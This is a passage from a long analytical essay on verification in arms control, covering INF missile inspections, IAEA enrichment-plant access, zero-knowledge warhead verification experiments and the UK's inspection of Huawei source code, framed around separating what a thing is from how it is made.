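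In the option that revealed least about the centrifuges, the inspectors would have stayed outside while plant staff carried a sealed detector around for them. The inspectors would have needed a way to verify remotely where the detector had been and whether the staff had used it correctly at each spot. Otherwise the staff could have held it next to a pipe they knew would pass. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult option and thought it might not be feasible.

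The hosts also disagreed with one another. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme and tried to agree on a common position. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses government documents to show that this effort went badly in its first year. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make its own inspection agreement for the plant at Almelo. All three partners had an interest in the design, so if one admitted inspectors, it could expose secrets that belonged to them all.

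Walker accepts that the partnership can be blamed for slowing safeguards at Almelo. But he thinks its value in preventing proliferation, together with the limited access the project agreed on, was worth more than a quicker deal by the Dutch alone would have been. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a set of recollections from PNNL, an American national laboratory, one participant remembers still negotiating in 1985.

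### Unannounced visits to the cascade halls

The compromise let inspectors into the cascade halls a limited number of times, without warning. The IAEA calls this limited-frequency unannounced access. Durst and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a visit can include the following steps.

1. The inspectors notify the national authorities and ask to enter the hall within two hours. They typically do this 4 to 14 times a year, on dates that the country cannot predict.
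2. Inside, they compare the equipment with reference photographs from an earlier visit, to see whether anything has changed.
3. They look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or withdraw it, and for new connections that would run cascades in series.
4. They use radiation detectors on the header pipes, which carry gas to and from the cascades, to check for highly enriched uranium.
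5. They wipe surfaces to collect samples that might contain traces of it.

Inspectors can do all of this without opening a centrifuge. Durst and colleagues stressed that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of the rotors, bearings, scoops and housings. The inspectors see how the machines are connected and what is flowing through the pipes. In terms of Drexler's ladder, they learn something about what the plant is, but only about its piping.

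The photographs would be valuable to a rival, so the operator keeps them at the plant, in a secure enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly. The joint seal prevents the host from altering the photographs without being detected.

Plant design can also make inspection easier. Durst and colleagues advised builders to run the header pipes overhead in plain view, or under removable floor covers, and to label or colour-code them. An inspector can then follow a pipe from one end of the hall to the other without searching among the machines. The operator can leave the parts that inspectors need to see in the open and enclose the rest, which is much easier to do before the plant is built than afterwards.

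Better instruments can upset this balance. At newer plants, the IAEA has used a laser scanner to record the layout in three dimensions and check it against the declared design. The scanner can detect small changes that an inspector comparing photographs would miss. But its images also capture intricate design details, so the host has to worry about who controls the data as well as who enters the hall.

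Hosts' restrictions leave gaps in the system. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on public holidays, so operators know inspectors will not come at those times. The IAEA's criteria allow inspectors to sample gas in the cascade hall, but hosts seldom permit this, so inspectors rely on samples taken elsewhere and on wipes.

Four visits a year would also leave at least eight months of the year without one, although the IAEA wants to detect highly enriched uranium within a month. An inspector might still find traces of it long afterward. A monitor left on the pipes can cover more of the time between visits, and the IAEA has used one that continuously checks the enrichment of the gas. In 2009 its use in the field was still limited, though Durst and colleagues expected the agency to install more detectors that give a simple "go" or "no go" result.

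The two hours' notice is also a compromise. It gives the host time to put away documents or cover something sensitive, but the inspectors presumably expect that it is too little time to remove secret equipment, restore the pipes, and clean away every trace of highly enriched uranium.

### Managed access

The enrichment visits are an example of managed access, in which a host follows agreed rules to shield unrelated secrets while an inspector checks a site. The UK government (2012) similarly defines it as a way to let people without security clearance into sensitive places under an agreed procedure. That definition comes from a joint exercise with Norway on inspecting the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Because Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, a careless inspection could have broken the rules against spreading them. The two countries used invented scenarios to work through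 this problem without that risk.

Mayhew and colleagues also use the term for the INF inspections of missile bases and support sites. Outside the nuclear field, governments have less experience with verification of any kind. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms-control agreements since the Second World War that required verification, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

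An inspection agreement can include the host's right to keep secrets. The UK's protocol on its safeguards agreement with the IAEA (UK government, 2024) recalls in its preamble that the agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". It also says that inspections should be no more frequent or intensive than necessary. These terms give the host grounds to object to a particular request, but someone still has to decide what the inspectors need. For enrichment plants, Durst and colleagues leave this to discussions between the national authorities and the IAEA, provided the agency gets enough information to confirm that the plant matches its declaration.

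How much inspectors need to see depends largely on what they are looking for. At Magna, the banned missile was big and no permitted American missile looked like it, so a tape measure at the gate would be enough. At Votkinsk, a permitted missile looked almost the same as the banned one, so inspectors needed an image of what was inside the canister. Enough enriched uranium for a bomb is small enough to smuggle past a guard at a gate, and the same machines can make both the permitted and the forbidden product, so inspectors had to go into the enrichment hall. In each case, the host could still hide how to make the most valuable parts.

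This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that know-what and know-how can be separated, but it comes from cases where a fairly simple physical measurement told inspectors what they needed to know. They could distinguish one missile from another by its length, and infer what the plant was making from the radiation from a pipe. The inspectors at Votkinsk didn't have to establish what an SS-25 could do in flight. That would have required knowing much more about the missile, and the Soviet Union would probably not have agreed to it.

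### Missiles and plants outside the inspections

Inspectors monitoring a plant's gate could see only what came out of that plant, and those visiting a cascade hall could see only what happened in that hall. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections. According to Baker, the agency's older system focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

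Governments responded by strengthening the inspections. States that accept an Additional Protocol to their IAEA agreement must declare more of their nuclear-related work, including the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors can ask to go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection and 24 hours otherwise. They can also visit other locations to resolve questions about the declaration. These powers let inspectors look in more places without requiring the host to explain how its centrifuges work.

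Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA system or in the INF system, and he says they detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. This is encouraging, but the record would look the same if a system had missed a violation that nobody ever discovered.

Detecting a violation does not make the other side stop, either. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. The right to monitor the gates had lasted 13 years at most and had expired long before, and measuring missiles there could not have settled a dispute about range anyway. In December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

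The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. Mayhew and colleagues note that each side had accused the other of violations and that the treaty's joint commission had failed to resolve these disputes. They recommend raising such concerns early and, where possible, in private, because governments find it harder to back down once a dispute is public. The CargoScan experts had needed five days at the plant in 1990, but both governments had already agreed to allow the machine, and the experts were arguing only about how to use it.

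## Can a measurement answer one question and reveal nothing else?

The INF Treaty eliminated missiles but not their nuclear warheads, and later treaties between Washington and Moscow also focused on missiles, submarines and bombers. Warheads are harder to inspect because their shape, their mass, and the make-up of their uranium or plutonium can all be secret, and an inspector would most naturally use these same properties to tell a real warhead from a fake.

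Physicists have looked for a measurement that answers the inspector's question and reveals nothing else. The instrument's design would then keep inspectors from learning how to build the system, with less need for escorts, curtains and rules about where visitors may walk.

### The 1967 field test

The United States tested a warhead inspection on itself in 1967. It had publicly offered to destroy some of its nuclear weapons and transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would transfer 40,000. It wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn by watching the weapons being destroyed. The test, Field Test 34 (FT-34), was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the government's arms-control agency had set up in 1963 to test disarmament measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.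 Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, whose plants hosted the test, had thought it would be of doubtful value, according to a commission memorandum (1967).

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test that measured how much classified information inspections reveal. Teams of inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers, examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, with four levels of access. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission watched every step and listed the classified facts on view. The inspectors picked up slightly more than half of those facts.

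| Access to the weapons | Classified items exposed | Fakes identified | All calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only: size, weight, visible features | 34 | 3% | 48% |
| Also a look through access doors, and a Geiger counter | 41 | 40% | 68% |
| Also neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 60 | 53% | 75% |
| Also X-ray plates | 112 | 62% | 80% |

Approving all 72 items would have been correct 56 per cent of the time, since 40 were real. At the lowest level, the inspectors did worse than that. They accepted nearly all the fakes and rejected 15 per cent of the real weapons. The agency concluded that many of these judgements were mostly guesses.

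More access helped inspectors identify fakes, but the number of secrets it exposed varied a lot. Going from the lowest level of access to the next exposed seven more classified items and raised the share of fakes identified from 3 to 40 per cent. Adding X-rays exposed 52 more items and raised the share by only nine points. These figures depend on which fakes were used, however. The organisers had designed three kinds that inspectors should have caught at successive levels, and a fourth, a converted Hawk missile warhead, that should have passed at all of them.

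Only specialists from the nuclear laboratories, who took part in a paper exercise afterwards, made no mistakes. They identified every item once they had information equivalent to watching the whole disassembly. Even then, some were only 99 per cent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force, because differences too small to see might matter. An expert can apparently see a nuclear weapon's entire design and still be slightly unsure what it can do, even though Drexler ranked knowing what a device can do below knowing what it is.

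The organisers did not try to hide anything during the test because they wanted to find out what would leak. Some leaks would have been easy to overlook. Inspectors could work out a radar's frequency by measuring its antenna, and one team picked up a tiny sample of material in a work area that staff had already cleaned. On the agency's estimates, a purpose-built facility with masked weapons and blended materials would help most at the lowest level of access, where inspectors could determine the least. It would expose one classified item there instead of 34, but it would still expose 59 at the highest level.

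The inspectors also analysed the uranium and plutonium that came out of the weapons, using laboratories that the host controlled. Plant staff cheated on 187 of these operations, for example by swapping material or altering an instrument. The inspectors caught them seven times, mostly because equipment failed or somebody made a mistake. Once, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of an instrument overnight. A final team of professional scientists caught none of the cheating. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory that analyses the material, which a host with secrets in its samples would find hard to accept.

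### Attributes, templates and information barriers

In FT-34, people looked at the X-rays, so they could learn whatever the plates showed. An information barrier replaces those people with a machine that measures the secret properties, applies an agreed rule, and displays only the result, such as a green or red light.

The rule might be an attribute check, which tests whether the item passes agreed thresholds, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, or a template check, which tests whether it matches a trusted reference. In their 2012 paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained that governments had so far preferred attribute checks, in particular because they need no classified object for comparison. However, a host that knows the thresholds can cheat by removing and keeping any plutonium above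 the required amount, and the warhead will still pass.

The Trilateral Initiative, on which Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002, used the attribute approach. According to Glaser and colleagues, it confirmed only that an item contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights) fell within agreed limits. A lump of suitable plutonium in a closed container could meet all these conditions without ever having been part of a warhead.

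A template check can catch a host that withholds some of the plutonium, and it can tell one type of warhead from another. But somebody has to obtain a genuine warhead as a reference, and the machine has to handle a detailed record of it.

With either rule, both sides have to trust the same machine. The host needs to be sure that it reveals only the agreed answer. The inspector needs to be sure that a green light reflects a real measurement, but the host will probably keep the machine before it is used and could tamper with it. Taking the machine apart afterwards could reveal tampering, but it could also expose any of the host's secrets still inside.

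An information barrier built with modern electronics is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). X-ray imaging cannot resolve parts that small, so neither side can easily rule out a hidden circuit.

### Sensor data that both sides can check

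Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a related problem in monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Suppose an inspector puts a seismic sensor on the host's territory to detect underground explosions. The host might replace the signal with a recording of a quiet day, and the inspector might use the sensor to send home information that the treaty does not allow. If the sensor encrypts its messages, the host cannot see what is leaving the country, but if it sends them unencrypted with no other protection, the host can forge them.

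Cryptography can let the inspector trust a sensor's data even though the host has read all of it. The sensor sends readable data with a digital signature, a number computed from the data and a secret key sealed inside the sensor. The host can check the signature with a matching public key, but it cannot sign false data without the secret key.

Simmons also showed that the signature itself can carry a hidden message. In some schemes, many signatures are valid for the same data, and whoever built the sensor can use the choice among them as a code. He called this a subliminal channel. The host therefore has to care who supplies the hardware, even when it can read everything the sensor sends.

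A warhead inspection is harder because the inspector must not see the data at all. A signature could prove that a green light came from the agreed machine and that nobody altered it on the way, but it could not rule out that the machine was rigged to mismeasure the warhead.

### The zero-knowledge protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed an inspection in which the machine would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers introduced in 1985 as a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

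They illustrated it with a host who has two bags of marbles and wants to prove that both hold the same number without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets and, for each pair, puts the same large, randomly chosen number of marbles into both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. The host then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and the inspector checks that the totals match. Both buckets might now hold 480,312 marbles, but the inspector doesn't know how many were there before, so the inspector learns almost nothing about how many marbles each bag held.

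A host with unequal bags could prepare one unequal pair of buckets to cancel the difference. This would work only if the inspector left that pair uncounted, which has a one in ten chance of happening.

The three published their version for warheads as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host fires neutrons through a warhead at detectors on the far side. Some parts block more neutrons than others, so the detectors would normally record an image of the warhead's inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the counts needed to cancel the image, like laying a photographic negative over its print.

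A detector might record 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, but only 4,000 behind one part of a genuine warhead. The host therefore preloads that detector with 6,000 counts before the inspection, out of the inspector's sight. The inspection adds 4,000, and the inspector reads 10,000. Behind a denser part, only 2,500 neutrons might get through, so the host preloads that detector with 7,500, and it also ends at 10,000. A genuine warhead thus produces a flat image that the inspector could have predicted before the inspection.

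The random noise must not reveal anything about the item either. A neutron count varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its expected value. If every preload were exactly 6,000, repeated readings would vary only because of the 4,000 neutrons from the inspection, by about 63. An inspector who took enough readings could work back from 63 to 4,000. But the host also makes the preload with neutrons, so it has its own random variation of about 77. The variances add, giving a total standard deviation of √(6,000 + 4,000) = 100. The same is true of 7,500 and 2,500, or any other split of 10,000, so every detector reads 10,000 ± 100 for every genuine item.

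Now suppose the host presents a fake that lets through 4,500 neutrons. The reading is 10,500, about five standard deviations too high. Chance alone would produce a reading that far off less than once in a million measurements.

The obvious way to cheat is to prepare a matching preload of 5,500 for the fake. To stop this, the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the item under test. The host has to prepare both sets before knowing the choice, and its options are all risky:

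- With two honest preloads of 6,000, the fake always reads 10,500.
- With two false preloads of 5,500, the reference warhead always reads 9,500.
- With one of each, both items read 10,000 if the inspector happens to match them as the host hoped. If not, the reference reads 9,500 and the fake reads 10,500.

The last option gives the host a one-half chance of escaping detection, and the host cannot do much better. It could preload both detectors with a middle value of 5,750, but each reading would then be 2.5 standard deviations from the expected value. An inspector might attribute that to chance once, but not if it kept happening.

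Each new round, with fresh preloads and a fresh choice, halves the chance again. After five rounds it is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. In slides for a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) gave the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

Measurement errors help a dishonest host somewhat. If an inspection covers *n* items, including the reference, and the instrument misses a mismatch with probability *β*, the host escapes detection with probability at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*). With ten items and *β* = 0.1, this limit is 0.19 in a single round, so the host has at least a 0.81 chance of being caught. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues derived the limit in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) and thought that such a high risk might already be enough to deter a host.

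Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the image is flat only when the preload fits the item. If a false preload ends up behind the genuine warhead, the inspector sees a pattern that depends on both.

### Laboratory tests

At first this was only a design supported by computer simulations. Glaser and colleagues acknowledged in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that nobody had yet demonstrated a practical system that made snooping impossible.

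Philippe and colleagues built a small system of this kind. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated liquid. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a bubble big enough to count in a photograph. The bubbles stay, so the tube stores its preload and adds the inspection counts to it without electronics. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets so the tube can be reused.

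The "warhead" was an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood, with a row of seven detectors behind it. The target total was about 1,200 bubbles per detector. An item identical to the reference gave readings scattered around that total, as expected. The experimenters then tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all produced clear differences.

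The fourth fake, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would give a result at least that unusual by chance about once in 77 tests. Whether that counts as detection depends on the threshold both sides agreed on. Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter criterion or more tests for such cases.

Errors in the host's own image of the reference also added to the noise, which could leak information over many inspections unless the host first took a much more accurate image. The experiment used only one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. It showed that the cancellation works for simple objects, but a state trying to cheat on a treaty would probably use a more elaborate fake than one made by moving a cube.

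Another weakness of fast neutrons is that different isotopes block them in similar ways, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable grade and still get a similar image. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) uses much slower neutrons to tell isotopes apart. Each isotope strongly absorbs these neutrons at its own set of energies, called resonances, so the energies missing from the beam identify the isotopes in its path.

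That information would be very useful to a rival, so the host puts a filter whose composition is secret into the beam. The inspector measures the reference item and the filter together, then replaces the reference with the item under test, keeping the filter in place. If the two spectra match, the items match, at least along the beam's path. The inspector cannot tell how much of the absorption came from the item rather than the filter.

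Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten to represent two of its isotopes. With about five minutes of measurement per object, they could easily tell a reference that was 90 per cent molybdenum from fakes with 50 or 10 per cent. They also tested a fake made of the right materials but shaped as a box instead of a cylinder. It matched the reference perfectly when they measured it end-on, but differed when they turned both objects by 45 degrees. The host supplies a new filter for each angle, so that the inspector always has more unknown quantities than measurements.

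This gives up some secrecy in return for better detection. Engel and Danagoulian credited the bubble-detector method with the highest level of information security. With their own method, the inspector sees a real spectrum, which contains information about the item even though it is mixed with the filter's. For example, if the item and filter together contain a certain amount of an isotope, the item can't contain more than that. The host would have to choose its filters carefully.

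The method also needs an instrument that records a detailed spectrum, which brings back the problem of trusting electronics. In their 2026 work, Kowitt and colleagues, including Danagoulian, replaced the digital recorder with about 500 ordinary centimetre-scale parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors. Both sides can X-ray the parts, test them or break them open. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window, which corresponds to a range of energies, and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal.

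The test used highly enriched uranium as the reference, depleted uranium as the fake, and another piece of uranium as the secret filter. One time window covered an energy that uranium-235 absorbs, and the other covered an energy that neither target absorbs strongly. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. An inspector would see only these counts and the time they took.

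The difference is large, but the two targets were simple and the test left out some of the difficult parts. Kowitt and colleagues did not test fakes with the wrong shape, and they based the result on two days when the neutron source was stable. They also noted that someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and that their checks did not cover the detector, the power supply or the cables.

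For the equipment as a whole, they suggested that the inspector supply several identical copies. The host would check all but two by destroying them, then use the remaining pair interchangeably. Someone who had doctored two of *n* copies would need exactly those two to survive, which has a probability of 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies.

### The reference item

A comparison can only show that two items are alike, so its value depends on one of them being a genuine warhead. A Sandia panel raised this problem in its 2015 review of the neutron proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues pointed out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that all the items a host declared could match one another perfectly and still be equivalent to an empty container.

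The usual proposal for ensuring that the reference warhead is real is to take it from a deployed missile. In Engel and Danagoulian's procedure, inspectors arrive at a missile base unannounced, choose a weapon at random, and accompany it under seal to the place where the host takes it apart. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to have fitted them with dummies. This is a good argument, but it rests on military practice rather than on the neutron measurement. Under the zero-knowledge protocol, the reference warhead also has to be present at every later inspection, so the two sides might have to guard it together for years.

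Marleau and colleagues also worried about accidents. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the first detector in the example above would read 6,000. Anyone could subtract this from 10,000 and find that the warhead lets through 4,000. If the warhead stood slightly out of line, the edges of its parts would show up in the image. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many, especially if the inspectors could keep the counts.

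An honest host therefore has reason to want few measurements, while the inspector needs repetition to catch a dishonest host. Repeating a zero-knowledge proof on a computer can take little time. Each warhead measurement, however, could take tens of minutes to hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that anyone could do many more than a few tens per item. They still thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute was one of the best parts of the proposal, and that other kinds of inspection could use this approach too.

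The cryptographic idea fits arms control badly in one way. A true zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because that person could have made up the record of it. Governments may want a record that convinces others, since other countries will ask for evidence that the two sides haven't colluded.

None of these methods has been used in a real inspection. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms-control agreement with another party. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

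### Declarations that a state cannot change later

Even a perfect measurement covers only the items that the host presents. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a way to track the rest of a stockpile through its records. The host would give the other side cryptographic commitments to those records. Nobody else could read the records from the commitments, but the host could not change them later without being found out.

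Each warhead would have a "Warhead Passport", a chain of commitments to which the host adds an entry whenever it moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. Each entry would come with a short zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead has not gone to an undeclared site. The other side could occasionally ask the host to open selected entries, which it would then compare with its own information. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any computation, including an AI model's, though they require a lot of extra computing.

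The seals combine an American and a Russian hash standard and hold as long as either one is secure, so neither government has to trust the other's standard. A 2005 report by the US National Academies had already suggested that countries exchange sealed lists of their whole stockpiles and open them gradually. Researchers showed a prototype of the passport system to the State Department in 2023.

The proofs concern the database and can't show that the records entered in it are true. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep their own inventories accurate, because an error could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon, and because foreign intelligence might notice if false records did not match satellite observations. This argument is fairly persuasive for warheads already in the inventory, but less so for a warhead that a state built in secret and never recorded.

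## Does reading the source code settle what a rival's software does?

Warheads are hard to inspect because the host will not show anyone the design. A software supplier who wants to sell to a suspicious country can show the design by letting that country's experts read all of the source code, the text programmers write to create a program. The experts would then be at the third level of Drexler's ladder.

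From 2010, security-cleared engineers in Britain read the code and tested the products of Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer of telecoms equipment. They found hundreds of flaws, but for years they could not show that the code they were reading had produced the programs running in British networks. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G mobile networks, although its experts did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the flaws.

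### The evaluation centre at Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the government vetted its staff, who needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

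The Oversight Board began work in 2014 to check that the centre was competent and independent. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and had no major concerns.

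This arrangement applied managed access to code, letting outsiders study Huawei's designs for years while the code stayed with Huawei's own subsidiary. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, government security teams approved the building for sensitive work, and teams from Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

Huawei had less protection for its products' weak points. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves. This happened in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). For a while, a foreign intelligence agency knew more than Huawei did about how to attack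 Huawei's product. A rival could use such knowledge without being able to build a base station, so a host that opens its code risks attack as well as copying.

### Matching the code to the program

Telecoms equipment runs a binary, a file of processor instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. The build also involves settings, scripts and components that other people wrote, and changing any of them can change the product. A supplier could therefore show inspectors harmless code and ship a program built from something else, and the inspectors would not discover this by reading the code more carefully.

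The inspectors planned to build the products from the code they had read and compare the results with the programs Huawei shipped. They first tried in 2011 and could not. Huawei's delivery team had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all the code and the environments for building it. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that Huawei had sent everything again by the end of 2017, and that every new package contained more code than the old one.

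This casts doubt on the board's early verdicts. The HCSEC Oversight Board told the government in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, and again in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". It gave these verdicts, its most reassuring, while the inspectors were reading incomplete code that they could not match to anything in use. The inspection could not have established that the equipment was as safe as the board thought, though it may have been.

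Getting the complete code did not solve the problem. Engineers from Huawei and the centre ran a trial on four products, and by early 2018 they could reliably rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, to match the version Huawei distributed. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other things their networks lacked.

The inspectors traced the difficulty to Huawei's build process. The simulated computers Huawei used to build its products still held leftovers from earlier builds, some of them irrelevant. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some could turn the same source code into different programs from one run to the next. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the products had "no end-to-end integrity" and that it had limited confidence in Huawei's ability to understand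 what went into a given build.

This result is awkward for Drexler's distinction. The inspectors had the design but could not make the product, which is the gap between his third and fourth levels. In most inspections that gap protects the host. At Votkinsk, inspectors could measure a rocket motor without being able to cast one. Here the gap made the inspection fail, because the inspectors could confirm that the design was the real one only by building from it.

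Rebuilding a program takes much less skill than developing its next version, so the inspectors could not have developed Huawei's next products even if every build had worked. But anyone who can rebuild a program has a working copy of it. Huawei could tolerate this because the copies stayed in Banbury, with its own subsidiary. A host that had to let a rival government build the software on the government's own computers would be handing over the software.

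### Reproducible builds

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the tools may record the build time or folder names, or process the parts in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone who starts with the same code and tools gets an identical file, and can check this by comparing the files' hashes, or fingerprints.

Britain asked Huawei for something slightly looser, which the board called binary equivalence. The program that the centre built had to be equivalent to Huawei's, but it could differ in ways that the inspectors could easily explain. This allows for build tools that don't produce identical output every time, but somebody has to examine each difference and judge whether it is harmless.

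By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, and Huawei had promised it for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted this as grounds for confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in use. The NCSC still doubted that equivalence would last, because each match resulted from a special project for Britain. It thought a well-run company's ordinary build process would produce matches.

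A match proves that particular code, put through particular tools, yields a particular program. The inspector can then stop worrying that the supplier showed one thing and shipped another. The inspector still has to find out whether the code is well made and secure, because if it contains a backdoor, a faithful build will contain it too. The board wrote in 2019 that the link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

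If the build tools are compromised, two parties who use the same tools may both produce the same corrupted program. An operator also needs to check that the equipment is running the matching file, either on the equipment itself or through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the program it has loaded.

### The defects in a base station

In 2018 the centre compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the mast equipment that communicates with phones. Huawei had meant the later version to include all its recent improvements. The inspectors looked at how both versions used OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library that needs to be kept up to date because it often handles data from strangers.

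The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. Whenever somebody discovered a flaw in the library, Huawei would have had to find and fix every affected copy. The later version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

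The inspectors also examined the program for a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources. They counted its calls to safe and unsafe functions that copy or format data in memory. Unlike the safe functions, the unsafe ones don't check how much room there is at the destination, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe functions.

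| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Formatting text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

They made this count in the compiled program. In the source code, they found instructions telling the compiler to replace a function whose name marked it as safe with an ordinary unsafe one, which removed the size limit. A reviewer who searched the source code for forbidden names could have missed those lines. The board thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

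The programmers presumably wanted to satisfy Huawei's internal checks, and there is no sign that they had the British inspectors in mind. Still, they made unsafe code look safe with a single line of text. Someone trying to deceive an inspector would have had many more options.

Across all products, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to the inspectors' improving methods and to a few especially badly written components, and did not take it as evidence that the products were getting worse. A count of flaws depends on the inspectors' effort as well as the product's quality, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

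In its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports, the board said it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei equipment. In 2018 the main reason was that nobody could trace the inspected code to the programs in use. By 2019 the poor state of the code was another reason. Even that assurance depended on the centre's long familiarity with the defects, which allowed the NCSC to tell Huawei exactly how to repair equipment already in Britain in an emergency. The NCSC had no such familiarity with Huawei's future products and expected them to be harder to manage.

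### Sabotage and bad engineering

The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It blamed basic engineering failures, which left weaknesses that "a range of actors" could exploit.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the oversight board's 2019 findings confirmed there were no "backdoors", or deliberate hidden entrances, in the company's technology (Huawei, 2019). The board had not concluded that. It had given the NCSC's view of what caused the flaws inspectors had found, and had warned that it could not be confident that the code they examined was the code in use. Inspectors who cannot be confident that they have seen the code in use cannot rule out a backdoor.

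Bad engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognise. A saboteur who wanted a way into a base station could leave out one size check. The omission would stand out in a well-kept program, but in one with hundreds of unsafe calls it would look like another careless mistake. Inspectors could find and fix the flaw without learning whether it was deliberate.

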